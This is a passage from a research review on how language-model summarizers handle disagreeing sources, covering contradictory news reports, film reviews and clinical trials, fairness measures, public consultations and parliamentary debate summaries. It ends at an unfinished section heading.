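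The model also scored 1.00 when the researchers simply asked it to write as a peer-reviewed historian. Its task was easier than that of CAMS, which has to find disagreements in full articles. The researchers had already extracted the conflicting claims and matched them in pairs, so the model only had to preserve the disagreement. The test also covered only one event, and a language model did the scoring.

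Liu and colleagues got much weaker results from prompting. They gave three models web pages that disagreed on controversial questions and asked for three-paragraph reports on 100 topics. Detailed rules about hedging, attribution and conflicts lowered the share of claims with a conflict from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but raised it from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B. The reports may have improved more than these scores suggest, because the measure can penalize sentences such as "one source reports this, another reports that", which a model that followed the rules well would have written.

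The best evidence for a simple remedy comes from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of 458 questions with about nine search results each. Expert annotators labelled how the results for each question related to each other. For 115 questions, the results contained conflicting opinions or research findings, and the right answer was a neutral account of the debate.

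Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a mode that reasons before answering, gave such an account for 36% of those questions. When it first had to name the type of conflict and then write its answer, this rose to 73%. When the researchers told it the correct type, it reached 88%. (An LLM judge scored the answers, and it agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100.)

So the model could often describe a debate but didn't detect when it should. Two calls to an ordinary model, the first to look for conflicts, might therefore achieve much of what CAMS does. Guan's comparison doesn't settle this, because the single-call model only had to summarize and cite. Conflicts are also easier to find when one question guides the search, and someone who wants a summary of ten articles on a recall hasn't asked a specific question, such as which factory was responsible.

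*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on texts with conflicting opinions. Weighing up the positions while writing worked as well as a separate step beforehand for some large models, but its results varied between models, while the separate step worked consistently. This consistency is a reason to prefer the separate step in a product whose developer may change the model later.

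### When one of the figures is out of date

When news reports contradict each other, it isn't always right to include both versions, because one may be out of date. For example, "30 killed" may be the count from the morning after an earthquake, and "47 killed" the count from that evening. Presenting them as rival claims would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist. Readers would be better off with only the later figure.

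Cattan and colleagues treat this as a separate type of conflict. In one of their examples, web pages give 35, 37 or 38 as the number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage, depending on when someone wrote them. The right response is to give the newest number, perhaps with a note that older figures exist. Outdated information explained 62 of their 458 cases, while misinformation explained only 5. (They chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't apply to searches in general.)

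In a sample of its failures, Gemini often hedged or listed several possible answers even when the sources agreed or only one figure was current. Naming the type of conflict first slightly reduced the share of appropriate answers to questions without any conflict, from 78% to 75%.

CAMS is partly protected against mistaking an updated count for a contradiction, because its first step adds missing dates to the claims. "30 dead by Tuesday morning" and "47 dead by Tuesday evening" don't contradict each other. But if an article doesn't give the time of its count, the contradiction model may classify the two numbers as contradictory. For such cases, Guan describes a policy of reporting both sides or holding back, which is a poor choice when the newer report has replaced the older one.

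Old articles also cause problems for citations. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which a program linked each summary sentence to three similar sentences in the news articles. For summaries by GPT-3.5, annotators judged that the linked text contradicted the summary in 13.3% of cases. Several of these links led to a sentence about an earlier or later time, when the facts were different. A reader who followed such a link could conclude that a correct summary was wrong.

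### Citing every article behind a claim

When reports disagree, it helps to know how many articles support each account. If three outlets report that investigators blamed the plant and one repeats the company's statement, a reader may want to give the two accounts different weight, although the three outlets may all be copying the same news agency.

Guan tested whether systems could find all the articles supporting a statement, using 100 topics from another news dataset, MultiNews. Each system received correct statements and had to identify the passages that supported them. When the evidence was spread over two or more articles, CAMS found 64% of it and the span method found 38%.

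Of the evidence CAMS cited for these statements, 75% was correct, compared with 61% for the span method. Its gain on this score therefore can't be explained by citing more articles regardless of relevance, which could also raise the score.

Grouping claims explains why the score was higher than the span method's. When Guan removed that step, the score fell from 64% to 31%, below the span method's. Without grouping, each claim remains tied to the one article it came from, even if four others report the same thing.

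### How long it takes to check a claim

Guan also measured how quickly people could check the citations. Three graduate students each judged 255 claims from each system. They saw each claim with its cited text and decided whether the text fully supported the claim, without knowing which system had produced it. They were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush.

| | Ordinary model | *Attribute First, then Generate* | CAMS |
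|---|---|---|---|
| Cited text per claim | 95 tokens | 34 tokens | 22 tokens |
| Average checking time | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Claims fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time to write a summary | 10 seconds | 28 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Relative cost | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

Checking time is roughly proportional to the amount of cited text, at 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per token for all three systems, so most of the time saved seems to come from shorter citations. In an earlier study by the span method's developers, short citations also cut checking time by almost half.

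Whether CAMS saves time depends on how many claims the reader checks. It takes 65 seconds longer than the ordinary model to write a summary but saves 22 seconds on each claim checked, so it saves time overall once the reader checks three. It takes 47 seconds longer than the span method and saves only 5 seconds per claim, so the reader would have to check about ten. Reading the articles in parallel cuts the writing time to about 35 seconds. However, these summaries covered fewer than three articles on average, and summarizing ten articles would take longer and cost more.

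About one CAMS claim in nine still had a citation that didn't fully support it. The automatic scores are similar but need care, because CAMS uses one family of checking models both to select claims and to verify sentences. When a model from that family scored the citations, CAMS led the span method by 10 percentage points. When Guan used an independent model, the lead was 8 points, so a little of the apparent advantage came from CAMS being tuned to the family of models that scored it. In the human judgments, the lead was 7 points. All of these tests used English-language news, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of text.

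In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. Retrieved passages and explanations written by a model both made them faster, but the explanations also made them trust the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. For complicated questions, people may have judged more accurately when they were sent to the whole document.

The graduate students in Guan's study judged only whether the cited text supported the claim, and they couldn't open the rest of the articles. This is a fair way to compare citations, but it can't show when a summary has silently resolved a contradiction. As with DroidRetriever's screenshots, no link leads to what the summary leaves out. A reader who checks the sentence about the supplier will find it in the cited passage but won't see the article about the plant in Ohio.

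## Reviews and clinical trials that disagree

When two newspapers give different causes for the same contamination, a reporter can investigate which is right. Two critics who disagree about a film may both be describing their own reactions accurately, so a summary has to convey the balance of opinion. Clinical trials fall between these two cases. Their results differ partly by chance, and statisticians combine them into one estimate.

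A summary of film reviews can be compared with the share of critics who liked the film, and a summary of clinical trials with the combined effect of the treatment. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024) used these numbers in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* to test whether summaries reflect their sources as a whole.

### Comparing a summary with the average

The films came from Rotten Tomatoes, a site that publishes the percentage of positive reviews for each film. For each film, models read about 27 critics' reviews and wrote a short verdict. A separate program scored how positive each verdict was, and DeYoung and colleagues measured how closely these scores tracked the site's percentages. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

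The trials came from Cochrane, a nonprofit that reviews medical evidence. Its reviewers pool the trials of a treatment in a weighted average. In the simplest version, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its estimate, so precise trials count for more.

Pooling trials can support a conclusion that no single trial supports. Suppose two trials each estimate an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.18. Neither result is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). The pooled estimate is also 0.3, but its standard error falls to 0.18/√2, or about 0.13, which makes it significant (p ≈ 0.02). A summary saying that neither trial found a significant effect would mislead readers about the treatment, even though it describes both trials accurately.

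A program called RobotReviewer judged whether each summary reported a significant effect, and DeYoung and colleagues checked this against the pooled result.

| Writer | Films: R² | Trials: accuracy | Trials: F1, averaged over both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.697 | 68.6% | 0.577 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 64.0% | 0.628 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 60.8% | 0.487 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 64.4% | 0.526 |
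| Pegasus | 0.530 | 71.4% | 0.568 |

All of these models are now outdated. GPT-4 may also have outscored people on films partly because its verdicts were about four times as long as theirs, which gave the scoring program more text to assess.

The accuracy figures for trials mean very little because between 65% and 69% of the Cochrane reviews reported no significant effect, so a program that always answered "no effect" would be about as accurate as the people. The F1 column is more useful because that program would score only about 0.4. RobotReviewer also makes mistakes. It classified one Cochrane summary as reporting no significant effect, although the pooled result was significant and Cochrane's authors wrote that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" in children with migraine.

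### Changing the order and the mix

The order of the reviews shouldn't affect a summary's verdict on a film. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the reviews of each film 100 times and found that most models' verdicts became more or less favourable depending on the order. Reordering the clinical trials sometimes made models switch between reporting an effect and reporting none. GPT-4's results varied less than most, although the researchers tried only ten orders per film with it to save money.

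A summary's verdict on a film should depend on the mix of reviews it summarizes. To test whether it does, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none were left. They then did the same with the negative reviews. The verdicts changed too little, and only a large shift in the reviews moved them much.

GPT-4's R² fell from 0.808 to 0.457, the largest drop of any model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second test used only films with mixed reviews. But DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized the original verdicts in training. A model that has learned that critics hated *Gigli* can say so without weighing the reviews it receives, so GPT-4's first score may partly reflect its memory.

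They also removed trials from 139 Cochrane reviews so that the pooled result flipped. GPT-4's accuracy on these was 53%.

Later models still have trouble with trials that disagree. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions about whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the evidence was uncertain or insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. It matched them on 92% of the questions where every study supported their answer, but on only 41% where none did, as with the two trials above.

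The 41% depends on DeepSeek V3's own classification of which answer each study supported, and it may have misclassified some studies. But the models in general did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain. Instructing them to consider the quality of each study didn't solve the problem.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract, scores fell to about 1 because the models reported the reversed findings. The researchers count this as a failure to reject false evidence, but a summary should arguably follow its sources. The result also shows that models respond when every source changes. Responding to a partial shift in the balance of evidence seems to be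 harder.

### Writing several drafts and choosing one

As a remedy, DeYoung and colleagues propose having the model write five different summaries. One program estimates the share of positive reviews in the input, another scores how positive each draft is, and the system picks the draft whose score is closest to that share. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, which 37% of critics liked, the drafts scored between 0.24 and 0.43, and the closest scored 0.41.

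This raised R² from 0.611 to 0.769 for Flan-T5-XL, but only from 0.808 to 0.814 for GPT-4. The same program scored the drafts and the final results, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. There is better evidence from a blind comparison, in which two of the researchers looked at 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries and significantly preferred the chosen drafts. (They took the pairs from those where the two versions differed most.)

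For clinical trials, the system could also abstain if no draft agreed with a majority vote of the trials' findings. With GPT-4 it abstained on 45% of the reviews, and accuracy on the rest was still 64%. A majority vote is also a poor target, since it would give "no effect" for the two trials in the earlier example.

Calculating the pooled result before writing about it seems safer. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent system that finds studies, extracts their results and pools them with standard statistics. In a demonstration, the system pooled studies of whether messages written by language models persuade people, and found that they had a small advantage of 0.14 standard deviations over the control conditions (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.23). The estimate depends on correct extraction from each study, but not on how a model words its summary.

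### What "reviews are mixed" leaves out

Opinions are harder to pool because people can disagree for different reasons. For example, ten people might review a film thriller based on a novel. Five haven't read the novel and love the film, and their reviews each score 0.9. The other five have read it and hate the film because of its new ending, and their reviews each score 0.1. All ten praise the acting.

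The average is 0.5, so "Reviews are mixed" matches it perfectly. The same summary would match just as well if all ten reviewers had found the film mediocre and scored it 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second, but a test that compares only averages can't detect this difference.

A more useful summary would be "People who hadn't read the novel loved the film, but people who had read it hated the new ending. Both groups praised the acting." This gives fans of the novel a reason to skip the film and everyone else a reason to see it. But if the scoring program gave this summary 0.6 because of the praise for the acting, the method of choosing between drafts would choose "Reviews are mixed" instead.

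DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one aspect of a summary, and that a model could do well on it while failing in other ways.

### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues, whose work came up in connection with contradictory news reports, split the overall verdict into seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Their system works in three steps:

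1. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about each aspect.
2. A fixed rule merges the critics' opinions into one verdict per aspect.
3. Another language model turns each verdict into a short sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The rule considers every possible set of verdicts w, where each aspect j is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). It measures the distance from each set to each critic c:

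d(w, c) = Σⱼ |wⱼ − cⱼ|

Here cⱼ is the critic's own score for the aspect, and the sum skips any aspect the critic didn't mention. The rule picks the set with the smallest total distance to all the critics. If several sets tie, it averages them.

For the thriller, suppose the reviewers are evenly split on the plot and six of the ten like the pacing.

| Aspect | For | Against | Total distance if "good" | Total distance if "bad" | Merged verdict |
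|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performances | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Pacing | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Plot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

When opinions are simply positive or negative, the rule is a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. This is because each aspect contributes separately to the total, and the side with more critics always has the smaller distance.

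This loses most of the disagreement that the method is supposed to preserve. The acting, which everyone praised, and the pacing, which four out of ten disliked, both get a 1. The tie over the plot is kept as 0.5, but the instructions for the writing model define only 1 and 0. The merged verdicts also leave out the critics' reasons, so the writing model can't report that the dispute was about the ending or that the people who disliked it had read the novel. Critics who don't mention the script aren't counted, so a single review could decide the verdict on it.

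Aghaebe and colleagues tested the method on 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. They compared it with two methods that leave the merging to the writing model. One, adapted from Fusion-of-N, gives the model all the reviews in one prompt, with an instruction to reflect the full range of opinions in the summary. The other has the model answer questions about the reviews before it writes the summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on five qualities. The table shows the scores for contrast, which is how clearly a summary expresses disagreement between reviewers.

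| Writing model | Fusion-of-N | Questions first | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | not reported | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |

Merging helped the Llama models a great deal, partly because they sometimes failed to write a summary when given the full reviews. For the film *The Words*, both wrote programming instructions instead. Merging made little difference to the Qwen models compared with Fusion-of-N, and it lowered the score of GPT-5, the strongest model in the test.

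Summaries based on merged verdicts score above 6 for showing disagreement, which is odd because the verdicts contain almost no information about it. The judge may be giving credit for contrasts between aspects of a film, such as "strong performances but a weak plot", which could be a fair summary even if every critic agreed. Given the full reviews of *The Words*, GPT-5 described the plagiarism story, named Jeremy Irons and reported that the acting had received some praise. Given only the merged verdicts, it praised the visuals and acting and criticized the plot and pacing, but didn't indicate that critics had differed.

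The method's consistency across models, which counted in its favour earlier, also looks less impressive because the writing model's task is easy. Apart from ties, seven verdicts of 1 or 0 allow only 2⁷, or 128, different inputs. Adding the counts and a few reasons would make the task harder, but readers could then learn from the summary that four of the ten reviewers disliked the pacing.

### Whether a summary covers each group

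One way to test whether a summary favours one group of reviewers over another is to compare proportions. If two thirds of the reviews are positive, about two thirds of the summary should be too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that this test fails when reviews repeat each other.

A hotel might have nine reviews, six positive and three negative. All six positive reviews praise the view, and the three negative ones complain about the noise, the breakfast and the lift respectively. To make two thirds of a summary positive without inventing anything, the writer would have to praise the view twice for every complaint.

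Li and colleagues instead measure how much of the summary each group's reviews support. They split the summary into simple statements and remove repeats. A language model then estimates the probability that each review supports each statement. The average for all the reviews is p, and the average for group k is pₖ. With K groups, the measure, called Equal Coverage, is

EC = (1/K) × Σₖ |p − pₖ|

A lower score means a fairer summary. One statement about the view can count for all six guests who praised it, so the summary doesn't need to repeat it.

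| Summary of the hotel | Share of praise | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, view again, noise | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| View, noise, breakfast, lift | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The longer summary is fairer by the Equal Coverage measure and more informative, although it would help to add that most guests were happy. Li and colleagues compared the measure with human judgment on 25 summaries of Amazon reviews where Equal Coverage and the test of proportions disagreed. Human ratings matched Equal Coverage on 17 and the test of proportions on 8.

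A serious weakness of the measure is that a summary can score as perfectly fair without covering any group's views. No single review of the thriller supports the statement "Reviews are mixed", so coverage is close to 0 for both groups, and so is the EC. This may also explain why, on all five of the paper's datasets, sentences picked at random from the sources scored at least as well as summaries by any of the 13 language models. A random sentence usually has support from only one source, so coverage is low for every group and the differences are small. Equal Coverage therefore needs a separate check on how much the summary includes.

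A second measure, Coverage Parity, detects consistent bias across many summaries. Differences cancel out if half of a model's summaries favour positive reviews and half favour negative ones by the same amount, but remain if all of them favour negative reviews. Most models over-represented negative Amazon reviews. With tweets, every model over-represented left-leaning authors, while with news articles most over-represented right-leaning ones, so the models had no single political slant.

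When summarizing Amazon reviews, almost all the models also tended to give extra coverage to whichever kind of review was most common. This is a bigger problem in a public consultation than for a shopper, because the smaller group may be the one a policy would harm.

Another way to avoid favouring one group is to balance the input. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) select a small set of reviews with about the same mix of sentiments, emotions and topics as the full collection, which leaves less text to process. But their simplest method starts with the reviews that contain the most common topic words, so it could easily miss a complaint that only one guest made.

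### Training models to cover groups more evenly

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained models directly on the two coverage measures. Their method, FairPO, is a form of preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request to teach a model to favour the better one.

To make these pairs, FairPO has the model summarize a set of reviews and checks which group the summary over-represents and which it under-represents. It then removes reviews amounting to 10% of the set from the over-represented group and has the model write a new summary, and does the same for the under-represented group. Of the three summaries, the one with the lowest EC becomes the better answer and the one with the highest becomes the worse. During training, FairPO also gives more weight to summaries that offset the model's overall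 bias. For example, if the model usually neglects positive reviews, a good summary that favours them gets more weight.

The table gives the averages for three small models on Amazon reviews and two collections of tweets, multiplied by 100.

| Model | EC before | EC after | Coverage Parity before | Coverage Parity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
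| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

The consistent bias fell by 62% to 73%, but the average summary's unfairness fell by only 12% to 21%. A company that publishes thousands of summaries would benefit from the first result, because its products would no longer all look worse in the summaries than in their reviews. Someone who reads one summary before buying a kettle would notice much less difference, because that summary may still be too positive or too negative.

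Annotators also compared FairPO's summaries with those from ordinary preference training that used the same fairness measure to choose its pairs. They judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 cases and the other summary fairer in 9. Each case covered eight short Amazon reviews, and the annotators agreed only moderately.

Simply prompting the model to reflect the mix of opinions also reduced the consistent bias, by between 39% and 52%. But when an LLM judge compared Gemma's summaries with and without the prompt, the prompted versions lost far more often than they won on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. FairPO's summaries were about as good as the originals.

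## Public consultations and the loss of minority opinions

Governments often ask the public to comment on a proposal before deciding on it. The UK government runs around 600 of these consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Reading them all takes officials a very long time, so governments have begun to use language models to sort and summarize them.

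Suppose a clinic asks 100 patients about replacing its telephone booking line with an app. Ninety-four like the idea because they are tired of waiting on hold. Six can't use the app, two because they are blind and four because they have no smartphone. A model summarizes the responses as "Patients welcome app booking, which would save them time on hold."

This summary is short and describes the majority accurately. But a manager who reads only the summary may close the phone line and leave six patients with no way to book. The manager could have guessed that people dislike waiting on hold. The six objections were the part of the consultation most likely to change the plan, yet the people who wrote them had no influence on the decision.

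An average score would hardly reflect the loss. If the summary represents each of the 94 patients with a score of 0.7 out of 1, and each of the six with 0.2, the average is 0.67. Adding a sentence that brought the six up to 0.7 would raise the average to only 0.70. If that sentence also lowered the other patients' scores by 0.04 each, the average would fall below 0.67.

### How DeliberationBank scores a summary

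DeliberationBank, a test described in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), scores summaries against one person's opinion at a time. Five of its ten questions about policy and society are yes-or-no, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five are open, such as how AI has changed the respondent's life. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models produced 750 summaries from sets of these 3,000 opinions.

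Six new people judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 judgments. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- representativeness, or how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gives
- neutrality, or whether it presents a balanced view
- policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it

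The raters also compared the summary with a second one on the same qualities. None of them had written any of the summarized opinions, so a low representativeness rating could mean either that the model had dropped a view or that nobody had expressed it.

The researchers used these judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that receives the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings. To score a new summary, they run the judge once for each opinion the summarizing model received, then average the ratings.

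The scores run from 0 to 1, but a rating r from 1 to 5 becomes (r + 1)/8 because the comparisons use a wider scale. The worst rating is therefore 0.25 and the best 0.75. Of the 18 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5-Mini had the highest overall average, 0.622 (about 4.0 on the raters' scale), and Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550 (about 3.4).

### Whose opinions score lower

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one on the Trump administration's tariffs and one on how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

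The first was to ask respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and to count those who answered "yes" as a minority.

The second method was to look for unusual text. A program converted each response into an embedding and compared it with its 20 nearest neighbours. It compared responses on tariffs separately for supporters, opponents and undecided people, and responses on AI within each of eight topics. On tariffs, the 10% of responses in each group that were furthest from their neighbours counted as the minority.

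The table shows how much lower the minority scored on representativeness.

| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Said that most people disagreed with them | up to 0.08, depending on the model | about 0.02 |
| Wrote something unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. The gaps are modest but very consistent. When the researchers applied the second method to all ten original questions, each model's average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040, so switching models would hardly help. Groups picked at random differed by only about 0.001.

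The groups of people found by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority wrote, as many others had, that they weren't sure about the effect of tariffs and that more data was needed. One of the unusual responses came from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha. A summary of how AI is changing people's lives can reasonably leave that out, so some of the gap reflects sensible selection.

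Neither method defines a minority as the smaller side in a disagreement, which is the most obvious definition. If most respondents opposed the tariffs, a supporter would count as a minority only if they felt outnumbered or argued in an unusual way. The study therefore doesn't measure how much worse the summaries represented the smaller side.

Average scores rose as the models were given more opinions, from 10 up to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to 300. The researchers see this as a failure to use larger inputs. But a summary of 300 opinions has to represent three times as many people as a summary of 100, so keeping the same average is not necessarily a failure. A random 100 responses may already contain most of the common views.

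The order of the opinions made no consistent difference for the two models tested, GPT-5-Mini and a Qwen model, with either 500 or 1,000 opinions. Summaries of news articles, in contrast, do show position bias. Order may matter less here because opinions repeat each other, so a view the model misses in the middle of the list will probably appear again elsewhere.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores come from DeliberationJudge, so they are only as accurate as its predictions. The researchers built it because general LLM judges agreed poorly with people. Given the same opinions, summaries and instructions as the human raters, no general model reached a correlation of 0.4 with their ratings on any quality. The better models reached 0.30 to 0.35 for representativeness and policy approval. Adding five worked examples raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.42 for representativeness but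 left it at 0.12 for informativeness.

DeliberationJudge did better, but its correlations were still moderate, ranging from 0.38 for policy approval to 0.49 for neutrality. Its predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of representativeness. It's unclear how much higher a judge could score, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so there is no measure of how closely two people with the same opinion would agree.

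The judge also depends heavily on training on the topic. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A government would have to collect new human ratings before using it on its next consultation.

A judge that is unreliable about individuals can still rank models, because its errors may cancel out over thousands of opinions. To check this, the researchers ranked five models twice, once by human ratings and once by the judge's. The two rankings were identical for informativeness, but for representativeness the rank correlation was only 0.60. A random order of five models would agree with the human ranking at least that well about one time in six (21 of 120 possible orders).

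The benchmark's ranking is too uncertain to show which model is best, because the top four models score within 0.008 of each other and the published margins of error don't account for mistakes by the judge. There is better evidence that GPT-5 summarizes opinions better than a tiny model does.

The gap between how well the summaries represent minority and majority opinions is more consistent than the ranking, but the judge could also have contributed to it. If the judge gives lower scores to opinions unlike those it was trained on, it will understate how well the summaries represent unusual opinions. Asking the people who wrote those opinions whether the summaries represent them well would settle this.

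### Canada's consultation on AI

The Canadian government asked the public about its AI strategy in October 2025 and received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that the government used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the responses and identify themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages.

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the published summaries on two subjects, education and trust, with what about 2,500 people had written on each. Each summary had six sentences. A person's coverage was the similarity between their response and the closest sentence:

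c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's response, sⱼ is the embedding of sentence j, and cos is the cosine similarity between them. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. This cutoff excluded 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust. These percentages mean little by themselves, because about 16% of a normal distribution lies below the same cutoff.

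Some groups were excluded far more than others. The summary of views on trust excluded 88% of a group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight. The one on education excluded 79% of a group that criticized educational technology, but nobody in a group that wrote about workforce skills. But it also excluded fewer than 1% of another group of sceptics about AI in education, compared with half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation, so dissent was only part of the explanation. Short responses also had lower coverage, and people excluded on one subject were more likely to be excluded on the other, which suggests that the way people write matters too.

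Mahajan also found a blurred viewpoint in the education summary, which reported that people had emphasized critical thinking over narrow technical training. The people whose responses were closest to that sentence wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training in AI, but the summary presented their objection as advice on how to design the courses.

The official summaries even had lower average coverage than six responses picked at random (0.51 against 0.57 on education). This comparison may be unfair, since members of the public probably write more like each other than like a government department. Staff also reviewed the results, so the models may not be responsible for every loss.

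### Speakers missing from parliamentary summaries

In a consultation, one response can stand for many similar ones, but a summary of a parliamentary debate also has to make clear who said what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers.

To test whether a summary included a speaker, the researchers gave the summary to a separate model, which had to reconstruct that speaker's contribution from the summary alone. They then scored the reconstruction against the original speech. If the summary left the speaker out, the model had nothing to reconstruct and the score was close to zero. If the summary credited the speech to someone else, the reconstruction was wrong.

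An example debate about spending money on doughnuts illustrates the advantage of scoring each speaker separately. John is in favour, Paul is against and Ringo prefers pastries. An ordinary similarity score gives a faithful summary 0.79 and one that omits Ringo's view 0.71. Scoring each speaker separately widens the gap, with scores of 0.77 and 0.51. But an accurate paraphrase gets only 0.56, so the measure still doesn't fully distinguish rewording from omission.

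Cunningham and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how a speaker's score depended on when they spoke. The table gives the scores calculated from its coefficients, first for summaries written in one step and then for a version with two intermediate stages.

| Model | One step: first speaker | Middle | Last | In stages: first speaker | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
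| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without the stages, the Claude models favoured early speakers and the two small models favoured late ones, often ignoring those in the middle entirely. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't significantly reduce the bias in any of them.

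In the staged version, the model first summarizes each speech under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then summarizes each heading across all the speeches and combines the results. This made the scores more even for every model, partly because the first speaker's score fell. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the middle speaker's score rose by 0.03 and the first speaker's fell by 0.09.

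The second stage was essential for the small models. Without it, when they summarized each speech and combined the summaries directly, Phi-4's score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while its score for the middle speaker stayed at 0.08. The choice of model mattered more than the use of stages, since GPT-5 working in one step scored higher at every speaker position than any other model did in stages.

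Staging didn't remove two other gaps. Speakers of languages with less text online, judged by the number of Wikipedia articles, scored lower even when the model received the official English translation. Part of this gap may be a measurement problem, because the program that compares each reconstruction with the original speech may also be weaker in those languages. Left-of-centre parties scored higher than others in summaries by the Claude models and in Phi-4's staged summaries, mainly because the summaries included more of their speeches and less because of false statements about the other parties.

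### Choosing the best of nine drafts

Another approach is to summarize each side separately. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about five short political texts from either the left or the right and asked it to summarize that side's view. They compared several ways to include more of the side's main points in the summary.

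Reranking was one of the most successful methods. Like the earlier method for film reviews, it picks the best of several drafts. Here, another model scored nine drafts for coverage and faithfulness. Ri and colleagues also used the scores to choose pairs of drafts for preference training, the approach behind FairPO. People then counted the main points in the texts and summaries.

| Method | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
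|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Model criticises and revises its draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on reranked drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

The trained model included more points and made fewer unsupported claims, but it still omitted more points than it included. Reranking can't recover a point that is missing from all nine drafts.

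An LLM judge works here, although such judges did badly on DeliberationBank, where they had to predict whether a stranger would feel represented by a summary. Checking which arguments a summary contains is a more definite task. In a test on 370 summaries built from known points, the correlation between a model's coverage scores and the true coverage was 0.71.

### How much space a rare view should get

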